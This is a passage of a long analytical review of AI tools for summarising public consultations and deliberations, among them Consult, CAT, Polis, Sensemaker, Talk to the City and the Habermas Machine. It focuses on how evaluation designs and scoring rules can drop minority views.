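| Middle four | 264 | 183 | 69% |
| Three rarest | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Consult was better at finding the most common themes than the less common ones. The rarest themes had too few labels to support a much stronger conclusion, and Consult found eleven of the twelve labels for one of them. But the table shows that the team could easily have tested this on all six questions.

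Views missing from the list of themes were the larger problem. Reviewers used the label "Other", for reasons that no theme covered, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". So roughly 240 times, Consult recorded no reason when the reviewer thought the person had given one that wasn't on the list. Some of these were reviewers' mistakes. Even so, this is a bad way to lose a minority view, because the results wrongly show that the person gave no reason.

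The reviewers checking the labels said they sometimes chose "Other" because they "needed a way to categorise responses with a negative sentiment". They evidently found it hard to record opposition using the neutral themes.

Reviewers found most of the points they had marked as "Other" in Consult's long list of topics from before the final merging. These points were lost when the model and the officials shortened the list, and reviewers said they should have trusted the original themes more. In later trials, officials chose from a long list instead, which seems a sensible change.

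### Reviewers who start from the tool's answer

The Scottish reviewers corrected the themes Consult had assigned rather than labelling responses from scratch. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, so they may have accepted a plausible but wrong theme or failed to notice a missing one. Either mistake would raise Consult's score.

The later evaluations used two reviewers for some responses, to measure how much people differ. The largest, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covers a consultation on health and disability benefits, for which 125 people checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Consult's F1 against a single reviewer was 0.816, while two reviewers' F1 against each other was 0.710. Results were similar for the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence on the water industry, which received more than 50,000 responses, according to the commission's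 *Independent Commission for Water*. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, higher than the groups scored against each other.

The Incubator for AI correctly concludes from the benefits consultation that reviewers agreed with Consult's labels more than with each other's, but the evaluation's design almost guarantees this result. Suppose two reviewers each start from Consult's labels and change them for a random 27 per cent of responses. Each will agree with Consult on 73 per cent, as reviewers did in this evaluation, but both will leave Consult's labels unchanged on only about 53 per cent of responses (0.73²). They will therefore agree with each other less than with Consult, however good or bad Consult's labels are. The actual reviewers agreed with each other on 65 per cent, so their changes were not random, but the comparison still favours the tool.

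Two policy advisers did better than the model in DSIT's first test, where they labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently without seeing the model's labels. They chose the same themes as a senior adviser 70 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the model. Consult has changed since then, so this may no longer hold.

One result from the benefits consultation suggests that Consult's scores depend heavily on how its labels are reviewed. Consult also labelled responses from a campaign run through another website. When two reviewers checked 1,000 of these responses per question, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. When single reviewers then checked 500 per question, Consult scored about 0.86. Officials revised the themes for the main consultation between these two stages. If they also revised the themes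 for the campaign responses, clearer themes might explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

The benefits evaluation gives even less information about rare themes than the Scottish one. Its rankings leave out every theme with under 5 per cent of the responses to a question, because small changes in a low count can move a theme several places. This makes sense for a ranking, but on a question with 4,992 checked responses, it could exclude a view that 249 people held. Reviewers also marked 4.5 per cent of responses, or about 3,200, as "None of the above". The evaluation cites this as evidence that the list missed no common themes, which is reasonable, but the figure doesn't show how many uncommon themes the list missed.

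### The Department for Transport's blind test

CAT uses Google's Gemini models. It runs the model several times to propose themes, with the responses in a different random order each time, then merges the resulting lists. This should reduce the effect of order seen in parliamentary debates. CAT also produces a separate list of "golden insights", themes that only a few people mention but that may matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and revise both lists. Several models then label every response, and a theme counts only if most of the models assign it.

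The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is the more informative of the British evaluations because it includes a blind test, in which people and the tool separately analysed the same set of about 9,100 responses to eleven questions. On its own, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified (75 per cent), ranging from 57 to 85 per cent on individual questions. When it used the human themes to label responses, its F1 was 0.75, with recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.71, so it tended to assign too many themes.

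In live consultations, where reviewers corrected CAT's labels, F1 was 0.93. The difference from 0.75 cannot all be due to reviewers accepting CAT's labels, because the live test used different questions and only 720 responses. But 0.75 is the safer estimate of how closely CAT matches people who have not seen its labels. Reviewers in the live test also found that CAT had misread the sentiment of some responses, which can lead to an objection being recorded as support.

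The golden insights are the only rare themes scored separately. Across the live consultations, 90 per cent of the final golden insights were already on CAT's list, and on the consultation about driving test bookings, 100 per cent were. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because reviewers could add a missing insight only if they came across it in the sample of responses they read. They would probably miss a rare theme that CAT had missed. In the department's own example, officials review 120 of 5,000 responses, which is enough to find themes that at least 5 per cent of people mention. A view held by one person in a hundred would be absent from such a sample about 30 per cent of the time, and a view held by one in a thousand almost 90 per cent of the time.

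The department also doesn't report how accurately CAT matches golden insights to the people who expressed them. The largest live check of labels covered only the main themes, and the blind test didn't separate rare themes from common ones.

To test for bias, the department compared CAT's accuracy across demographic groups. About 1,200 people, recruited through a website for paid research participants, answered three questions and gave their age, disability status, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. The researchers calculated F1 for each answer and used a regression to estimate how much it varied with each characteristic. The characteristics together explained almost none of the variation in F1. F1 was about 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and about 0.03 higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents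 than for white respondents.

This is good evidence against a large bias in labelling, at least among people comfortable with online surveys, but only 11 respondents were 70 or over and only 7 had no formal qualifications. The test also began with themes that people had written, so it cannot show whether CAT is less likely to create a theme for a point that mainly one group makes. The benefits evaluation partly addressed this by checking how often reviewers chose "None of the above", and the rates were almost identical for respondents with a disability (4.41 per cent) and without one (4.39 per cent).

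However, neither test compared people by opinion. A tool could be equally accurate for men and women, and for disabled and non-disabled people, and still leave out the views of everyone who rejects a proposal for an unusual reason, if those people are spread across the groups.

### Four models reading the same comments

All these scores treat a human reviewer's labels as correct, but reviewers often disagree, as do models. In the study of 1,260 comments on a US food-assistance rule, Najera and colleagues used the disagreements to decide which comments a person should read.

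When each of the four models named a comment's main argument in its own words, all four agreed on only 1.4 per cent of comments, even after a program grouped similar labels. On 78 per cent, they gave three or four different answers. For example, a convenience store worker wrote that a fixed minimum stock would leave perishable food to spoil. One model labelled this "small store burden" and another "inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but an official counting themes would see a complaint about regulation in the first and about wasted food in the second.

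The researchers then gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same comments. Full agreement rose to 30 per cent, but the models chose the right category only 41 to 70 per cent of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list suppresses disagreement without resolving it, since a model that has to choose a category from the list can't show that a comment fits none well. An approved list of themes in Consult or CAT could have the same effect.

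They propose keeping each model's label and sending the comments on which models differ to a human reader. CAT already has much of the necessary information, because several models label each response, but it takes a majority vote. If only one model in three detects an unusual argument, the vote removes it. The Department for Transport lists using such differences to flag responses for expert review as a possible improvement, which would probably be easy to add.

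Agreement between models would still not prove that they were right. In two of the four comments that Najera and colleagues discuss in detail, the human annotator chose an interpretation that no model had offered (though with a single annotator, this might just be one person's reading). Models may also miss the same arguments. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on comments on proposed US rules, found that when models were asked how a rule should change, they mostly made the same claims as government and industry commenters, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Models that seldom produce an argument might also be less likely to recognise it, though writing a comment is a different task from labelling one.

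### 90,835 responses against a vaping restriction

Consult and CAT both count how many responses mention each theme. These counts are weak evidence of public opinion because respondents are self-selected and bots sometimes submit responses. In October 2023, the UK government consulted on plans for a "smokefree generation" and on youth vaping. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots, and almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The study, by Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of Bath, found that four in five of the remaining respondents supported the restrictions.

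If the department had counted every response, support would have been at most about 19 per cent. The same opponents were either a fifth of the respondents or part of an overwhelming majority, depending on whether officials filtered the responses. The decision whether to filter therefore affects any rule that gives views space in proportion to their numbers or defines a minority view by a percentage.

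Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the responses contained only multiple-choice answers, which a simple script could submit, although some news reports attributed them to AI. A tool that sorts written answers would have had no text to sort. A similar campaign today could use a language model to write tens of thousands of objections, varied enough that grouping near-identical responses would not detect them. These objections would then be included in the themes as well as the totals.

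The health department says its controls worked, and it excluded the flagged responses. But the researchers could not check the classification independently. Genuine opponents of a proposal may also find a consultation through social media, answer only the question they care about and leave the text boxes empty. If a filter treats this pattern as a sign of a bot, it will remove some real dissent before it reaches any tool or official.

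## Platforms where participants vote: Polis, Sensemaker and Talk to the City

Consult and CAT have to infer each participant's views from their response. On some platforms, participants record their own views by voting on each other's statements. If a summary claims that most people wanted a trial closure of Mill Street, anyone can look up the statement about a trial and count the votes, which makes false consensus much easier to catch. This check isn't possible for views that were never put to a vote. The platforms also use the votes to choose which statements to feature in a summary, and the way they choose can leave people out.

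### From votes to opinion groups

Polis, the best known of these platforms, is open-source software that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for others to vote on. The votes form a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. In large conversations, most of the matrix is empty because there may be thousands of statements and most people vote on fewer than a hundred.

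Polis uses the matrix to place participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike lie close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that about 75 per cent ended with two groups. The software is normally limited to reporting between two and five. It excludes anyone who cast fewer than seven votes from the grouping, unless they had voted on everything available to them.

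Polis sorts participants into groups to protect minorities, including large ones. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives the example of a conversation in which 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another. A list of the most popular statements would come entirely from the first set. Polis therefore also shows the statements that best distinguish each group from the others, and scores every statement by its support across groups.

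### A score that needs every group

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the non-profit organisation that maintains Polis, defines the score. If *A* members of a group agree with a statement and *V* members have voted on it, the group's estimated support is (*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2). The added numbers set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep it from swinging wildly after one or two votes. The score multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

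score = (*A*₁ + 1)/(*V*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1)/(*V*₂ + 2) × …

Suppose all 100 people who commented on Mill Street vote on four statements. The table shows how many agree with each statement, and its scores if Polis finds two groups (supporters and opponents) or three (with the opponents split by their reasons).

| Statement | Supporters (70) | Opponents on cost (20) | Opponents on principle (10) | Score, two groups | Score, three groups |
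|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | 68 | 3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Close it in school hours only, with cheap barriers | 45 | 19 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Leave it open and add a crossing | 40 | 12 | 6 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| The council has no right to close a public road | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Closing the street is the most popular option, with 71 votes, but nearly all of them come from one group. Its score across the two groups is (69/72) × (4/32), or 0.12. The school-hours closure has only 65 votes but scores higher, at (46/72) × (21/32), or 0.42, because most members of both groups support it.

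The objection on principle correctly ranks last on a measure of agreement, since only the ten share it. It could only appear among the statements that distinguish opponents from supporters. But twice as many opponents object to the cost, so a statement about cost would probably represent the opponents better. A summary based on these results could therefore omit the ten, as the first Mill Street summary did.

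If Polis puts the ten in a group of their own, their objection becomes the obvious statement to represent that group. They also gain something close to a veto, and the school-hours closure drops below the crossing even though nobody has changed their vote. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, and explains that even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring highly. It also acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

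Polis's groupings are hard to check because it updates them as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, and exports only the final state. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exports. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, he got more groups than Polis had reported in 33 and fewer in nine. Neither count is necessarily right, but a report that a town has "two opinion groups" partly reflects how the software works.

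The score can also favour a small group's preferred statement over one with equal approval rates in both groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 support. If 60 per cent of each group support it, the product of the approval rates is 0.36 (ignoring the small correction for low counts). If all 30 members of the small group support it but only 30 of the large group do, the product rises to 0.43. For a given total number of supporters, the product is highest when each group supplies half of them. Remesh, a similar platform, instead uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which gives the evenly supported statement the higher score.

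Blair and colleagues prefer not to rely on a single set of groups. One of their alternatives scores a statement higher the more often pairs of its supporters disagree about other statements. This method handled missing votes significantly better than the Polis method. It would not help the ten, who presumably agree with each other about most things, because it also rewards common ground.

Selection rules designed for representation do more for minorities. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compared several rules on American opinions about protest. On the divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions left some people with no selected opinion they approved of, about as many as choosing at random did, or more. Choosing opinions with support across political groups did better, but usually not as well as rules requiring proportional representation. Those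 rules entitle a group that shares an opinion to representation once it is large enough to fill one place. With 100 people and five places, that takes 20 people, so a minority of ten would still have no guarantee.

### Statements that few people see

Some views disappear before any scoring, because Polis also decides which statements people see. Its formula favours new statements and ones that separate the groups, but it also favours agreement. Other things being equal, a statement's chance of appearing next is proportional to the square of (*A* + 1) / (*S* + 2), where *S* is the number of responses so far. After ten responses, a statement that everyone accepted has 11/12 and one that everyone rejected has 1/12, so Polis is 11², or 121, times as likely to show the first. If the first ten people to see the objection on principle were all supporters of the closure, few others might ever see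 it. (A bug made the choice random from March 2025 to July 2026, according to Gelauff, which might have helped unpopular statements.)

Organisers also remove statements, and in the conversations that Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45 per cent of those that participants submitted. Some rejected statements had already received votes, and these had drawn less agreement than comparable ones, mainly because more people had passed on them. That suggests organisers were mostly removing irrelevant or confusing statements, not unpopular ones. However, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, report seeing moderators remove "perfectly reasonable positions" that challenged the assumptions behind the question. The Canadian government's questions may also have discouraged this kind of dissent. The final vote counts would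 not show that these views were missing.

### Claude summarises Bowling Green

Small and colleagues, from the Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic, were among the first to try language models on Polis data. They used Anthropic's 2023 Claude models on a 2018 conversation in which about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve the area. Polis had identified a more progressive group and a more conservative one.

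The first model could process only part of the conversation at a time, so the researchers had it summarise batches of statements with their votes and then merge the results. According to one summary, the first group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A reader learns almost nothing from this, because disagreeing with a call to help addicts is very different from disagreeing with a call for longer prison sentences. A newer model could process the whole conversation at once and produced much more specific summaries, for instance that the progressive group overwhelmingly supported a fairness ordinance and the conservative group opposed it.

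Small and colleagues judged that the early summaries agreed with their own analysis of the data and that the later ones were much better, but they did not measure accuracy systematically. One of the later summaries lists investing in education as a point of consensus and increasing funding for schools as a point of disagreement between the groups. These could both be true if they refer to different statements, which anyone with the voting data can check.

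Their warnings have held up well. They said that models could invent details, and that political bias could affect what a summary emphasises. To measure that bias, they had Claude vote on the statements itself, and its votes were significantly closer to those of the progressive group. This is a good reason to check whether its summaries favoured that group, but it doesn't prove that they did. They also pointed out that every summary leaves things out, and suggested having a model rate how well a draft represents each comment, so that a human editor can look at the comments with the lowest ratings. Mahajan's tool for officials is based on much the same idea.

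Claude also wrote statements that it expected both groups to support, such as "Our differences make us stronger together." That statement might well have scored highly with both groups, but it would have given the council nothing to act on.

Later research has tested the Polis method more than the language models. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, compared the Polis summary with two alternatives. One used social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, and was meant to portray all perspectives. The other was meant to keep the comments within each perspective consistent. According to Gelauff, participants felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by the Polis one.

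### Sensemaker

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built Sensemaker, a set of tools that turns statements and votes into a written report. A model sorts the statements into topics and subtopics. For each subtopic, a program then uses the vote counts to select the statements with the clearest agreement and the clearest disagreement, so the model doesn't decide what counts as consensus. The model summarises the selected statements under "common ground" and "differences of opinion". Each summary cites the statements behind it, so readers can check the original wording and votes.

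This is a sensible division of labour, but Jigsaw's 2025 documentation for version 1.0.0 describes several features that could hide a minority's views. The program ignores statements with fewer than 20 votes, which prevents two votes from looking like broad support. But in Gelauff's 119 conversations, only about half of the 43,542 statements had at least ten votes from people other than their authors, partly because organisers had rejected so many. An unpopular statement that Polis seldom showed could easily fall below the limit.

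A statement that ten people support and ninety reject may also fit under neither heading, because it is neither common ground nor an even split. The documentation's example adds up all participants' votes regardless of group, so a large enough majority could create "common ground" without any support from the other side. Small and colleagues had warned against this kind of return to majority rule.

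The overview is the part of the report that a busy official is most likely to read, but it doesn't refer to the sections on common ground and differences. It draws on a separate list of themes, which the model finds from the text of the statements without using the votes. The percentages beside its topics are shares of statements, not of people, so a few prolific writers can raise them. Elsewhere, the report labels agreement on each subtopic from "high" to "low", but only in comparison with the other subtopics, so a subtopic could be labelled "high" even in a bitterly divided conversation.

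Bowling Green also hosted Sensemaker's first large test. In February and March 2025, nearly 8,000 residents used Polis to discuss the next 25 years and cast over a million votes, and Sensemaker produced the report. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* says that 90 per cent of the local leaders surveyed understood the community's wishes better afterwards, and that they estimated an average saving of 28 days' work. The saving is plausible, since Small and colleagues estimate that analysing an ordinary Polis conversation takes dozens of hours. But leaders who had not read the thousands of statements could not tell what the report had left out.

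### Ninety-four per cent felt represented

Jigsaw then worked with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, on We the People, which asked over 2,400 Americans in September 2025 what freedom and equality meant to them. Schirch and Goldberg (2026) describe three rounds in *Visualizing "We the People"*. Participants first answered in their own words, and an AI system asked follow-up questions. They then explored and responded to an AI-generated map of everyone's opinions. Finally, the system wrote 26 statements meant to express broad consensus, and participants rated them. Most got over 80 per cent agreement.

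Ninety-four per cent of participants said their views were accurately represented, and about three quarters said they understood opposing views better. Goldberg works at Jigsaw, so this is not an independent evaluation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?*, a directory entry, reports that the share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40 to 68 per cent.

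These answers are useful because people know their own opinions, and if the system had badly distorted what most of them thought, many would presumably have objected. Showing participants the result also follows the advice of Small and colleagues, and few of the consultations described earlier did anything similar.

The 94 per cent figure still can't show whether minority views survived. Six per cent of 2,400 is 144 people. The Napolitan Institute (2025) mentions "a small minority who reject the founding ideals of freedom and equality", and the overall figure might have been just as high if all of them had felt misrepresented. Breaking it down by opinion would show whether the unhappy six per cent were scattered at random or mostly on one side of an issue.

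Participants can also feel included by a summary that omits their actual argument, because they recognise their values in its broad statements, especially when these are about freedom and equality in general. Showing some participants a summary of a different group's conversation on the same question could test this. If 85 per cent of them also felt accurately represented, most of the 94 per cent would reflect how agreeable the statements were. Schirch and Goldberg call for trials on more politically charged topics, where a high score would be harder to get and more impressive.

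### Looking for the claim that divides people

Talk to the City, another open-source tool, works with free text such as interviews and survey answers. A language model sorts the comments into topics and extracts claims, each linked to an exact quotation. The tool's reports listed the most frequent claims first, so an argument that one person in ten made would appear well down the page.

*Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that looks for disagreement instead. For each subtopic, the model reads every speaker's claims and writes a statement, the "crux", that would split the speakers as evenly as possible into those who agree and those who disagree. It also assigns each speaker to a side and explains why. Readers of a report organised this way would find it hard to miss that a group was divided. But aiming for an even split favours large factions. On Mill Street, the closure divides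 people 70 to 30, and whether the council has the right to close a road divides them 90 to 10, so the model would probably write the crux about the closure.

The prototype also tries to identify the most controversial pairs of cruxes, but its formula is questionable. Each speaker adds 1 to a pair's score if they agree with one crux and disagree with the other, 0 if they give the same answer to both, and 0.5 if their opinion on either is unknown. Suppose the two cruxes are "Close the street" and "Keep the street open". If all 100 residents wanted it closed, each would agree with the first and disagree with the second, so the pair would get the maximum score of 100 even though the residents were unanimous. A pair on which nobody had expressed an opinion would get 50.

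The larger difference from Polis is that nobody votes. The model predicts which side each speaker would take and counts those predictions. In a trial on essays about AI, it recorded the writer Katja Grace as disagreeing with a crux because of a claim that work on AI capabilities is crucial for making AI safe. That claim came from a list in her essay of other people's opinions, which she was responding to. The developer found the mistake by following the link to the original quotation. Asking the speakers to vote on the cruxes would catch such errors without anyone having to search for them.

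## The Habermas Machine: group statements trained to win approval

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a "group statement" that the members of a small group should be willing to endorse, whereas the tools described so far are meant to report what people think. Like Talk to the City, it predicts people's preferences, but it then shows them its text and lets them vote on it and criticise it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their account proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions.

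### A simulated election

The 5,734 participants lived in the UK and mostly worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Each member privately wrote an opinion averaging 65 words. A drafting model then generated 16 candidate statements from all of the group's opinions. This model was a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model, that the researchers had trained further on highly rated group statements.

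A second, smaller model, the reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on that member's opinion. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings. If it gives statements A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that the member prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

With scores of 1.2 and 0.5, for example, the member has about a 67 per cent chance of preferring A.

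The scores produce a predicted ranking for every member, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the rankings. The method compares the candidate statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method gives priority to the larger victories.

The system repeats this procedure to produce several winning statements, which the members rank themselves. Each member then writes a private critique of the top statement. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and that top statement, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the top statements from the two rounds.

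A view can still be lost before anyone votes, because no voting rule can restore an objection that none of the 16 candidate statements mentions. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no special mechanism for making the candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates.

### The comparison with human mediators

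To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

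A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than the human mediators'. They saw no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view or fairly summarised the opinions, so the machine's higher approval probably didn't come from representing minorities better. But the panel could have missed a small difference in either direction, and it rated only first statements because the human mediators had no critique round. The main evidence that the machine helps minorities comes from its revised statements.

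### What a minority weight of 0.36 means

Before the discussion, group members rated their agreement with a position, such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues counted members on the less popular side of neutral as the minority, which on average made up 29 per cent of the group. They then estimated how much weight the group statement gave to the minority's opinions.

They began by turning each opinion and group statement into an embedding of 768 numbers. They did the same for two sentences that gave opposite answers to the question, such as "We should raise taxes" and "We should not raise taxes". The line between these two embeddings is a position axis. If *y* is the embedding of the "yes" sentence, *n* that of the "no" sentence and *e* that of any other text, the text's position can be written as

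*p* = (*e* − *n*) · (*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|²,

which is 0 at "no" and 1 at "yes". Both ends of the axis are about the same topic, so this measure should capture stance better than ordinary cosine similarity does. Members' positions on the axis had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings. That is reasonably good, but it leaves more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

Suppose that five Mill Street residents use the machine. Three support the closure and have positions of 0.8, and two oppose it and have positions of 0.3. A group statement at 0.6 is a mixture of the two sides in which the opponents have a weight of 0.4:

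0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The opponents are two fifths of the group, so this weight is exactly proportional. The researchers estimated such weights with a regression across all groups with the same split, then averaged the results. In first statements, the minority's weight was 0.29, the same as its share of the members. In revised statements it was 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, which is somewhat more than its share.

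The weight depends only on where a statement lies between "yes" and "no", so weakening the majority's position raises the minority's weight just as much as including the minority's reasons does. Suppose the machine had written "We all want Mill Street to be safe and pleasant". This takes no side, so it might fall in the middle of the axis, at 0.5. The opponents' weight would then be 0.6, well above their share of the group, although the statement contains neither of their objections. The researchers also found that 96 per cent of group statements lay within the range of their members' positions, but a vague statement would usually fall within that range too.

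A single axis also puts all opponents in roughly the same place. If one of the two residents objects to the cost and the other on principle, the measure can't show whether the statement mentions both reasons, one or neither. The difference would appear mainly in the rest of the embedding, which this analysis leaves out. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure imperfect for a related reason: common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue, not just a mixture of the original opinions.

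The groups were also tiny. Even one person is 20 per cent of a group of five. A 126-word statement has room for five people's main points, so these results are little evidence of how the machine would treat a view held by one person in a hundred.

### Who changed their minds

Members rated their positions again after the session. The group had disagreed at the start in about 77 per cent of rounds. The majority then grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the experiment, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

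This difference probably understates the pull towards the majority. In a group split four to one, four people could join the minority but only one could join the majority, so if everyone were equally likely to switch, minorities would grow more often than majorities. The opposite happened, so people in the minority must have been considerably more likely to switch, unless much of the movement came from members who started out neutral.

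None of this proves that the machine put pressure on anyone, because the majority may have had better arguments. Tessler and colleagues tested whether members moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way, and found no such relationship. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. But the statements, or the process of ranking and criticising them, did have some effect, because another 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator came no closer to agreement on average.

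A record of a deliberation can miss dissent if opinions are collected only at the end. In one experiment, 23 per cent of groups were unanimous before the session and 39 per cent were unanimous afterwards. A decision-maker who saw only the final positions would not know that many of the unanimous groups had started out divided, or what the dissenters had said before they changed their minds.

### Agreeing with a statement

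The researchers measured endorsement by asking members, "do you personally agree with this statement?" That is a sensible way to test a shared position, but an odd way to test a record of what people said. Each of the hundred Mill Street respondents could accept the accurate summary as true while agreeing with only one of the three positions it describes. Nearly all of them would probably agree with "Children should be able to walk to school safely, and the council should spend its money carefully," but a councillor couldn't tell from that statement whether they want the street closed.

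Approval is a risky training target for a system whose output people might read as a record of the deliberation. The reward model was trained mainly on rankings of statements by agreement, but also on quality ratings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election, which relies on this model, did the most to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. If mentioning an objection makes a statement less popular with everyone else, the election will tend to select a statement that softens the objection or leaves it out.

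Seeking approval can also favour including objections, because people whose objection is missing may rank the statement lower. As the developers point out, members may also endorse a statement that describes their disagreement fairly. How much this protects the minority depends partly on the voting rule, and in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticise the Schulze method as "inherently majoritarian". They add that the finding on minority influence is an average, so it guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group.

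To see the problem, suppose the five residents rank three statements as follows.

| Statement | Three supporters | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street | 1st | 3rd |
| Close it in school hours only | 2nd | 2nd |
| Leave it open and add a crossing | 3rd | 1st |

Closing the street beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method even though both opponents rank it last. The school-hours closure loses, although nobody ranks it last.

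Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 40 per cent of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 60 per cent of the statements to it. The two opponents both prefer two of the three statements (67 per cent) to full closure, so they can block it. The supporters make up the other 60 per cent of the voters, so their threshold is only 40 per cent. They prefer both other statements to the crossing, so they can block it. The school-hours closure is the only statement that no coalition can block.

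This would make it harder for a majority to impose a statement that the minority strongly dislikes. It would not guarantee that the minority's reasons appear, because a veto can only remove statements. A vague sentence about safety might survive because nobody dislikes it enough to block it. The researchers tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so there is no evidence yet of how real groups would use the veto.

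Blandness is likely to be a bigger problem in large groups, where Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". If the statement is meant to serve as a record, it would make more sense to ask members whether it accurately reports their own view and reasons, which is closer to training a model to cover groups evenly.

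### Letting people correct the draft

The critique round is the most useful part of the system for anyone who writes summaries. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might like a later version just because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everybody wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements. Members ranked those statements higher, so the critiques must have improved the text, at least in the members' judgment.

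Tessler and colleagues suggest that first statements appeal to the majority and prompt critiques from the minority, which then move the revised statement closer to the minority's view. This explanation fits the rise in weight from 0.29 to 0.36, and it is plausible because people can easily tell when a draft omits their own objection. On Mill Street, one of the ten could notice the omission without any embeddings and write "You left out that the council has no right to do this". The Canadian and British consultations described earlier do not seem to have given respondents a comparable chance to correct the official summary.

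A critique may not lead to a correction, though, because the revised statements go through the same simulated election, where a version that adds the objection can lose to a more popular one. People who write clearly may also benefit most from critiquing. The developers warn that the reward model could misinterpret people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English, and it has to interpret their critiques too.

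The experimental groups were too small to test critiques at the scale of a national consultation. For 1,000 residents, Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. As with other hierarchical summarisation, the first round could drop an objection raised by one person at every table. The developers argue that participants could inspect the statements at each level. That would help a lot if residents could also compare tables and see that the same objection had been dropped at others.

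### Objections to agreement as a goal

In May 2025, *Science* published a letter by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short summary by the research group MINT, they argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and that this trust may stem from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. A participant could mistake the winning statement for the result of a neutral calculation, without realising that somebody had chosen a majoritarian voting rule.

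In *Computation and Deliberation*, a 2024 post for *Communications of the ACM*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a similar concern that people may examine a statement less critically if they think it comes from a neutral source. One exploratory result from the original study suggests that opinions can converge without a machine's authority, because they also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. A more direct test would be to show different participants the same statement, with either a person or a machine named as its author.

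Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and how morally inclusive it is. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in reaching their own conclusions through discussion, and denies that Habermas wanted deliberation to be designed to reach consensus. On this view, a high endorsement score doesn't show that the deliberation was good.

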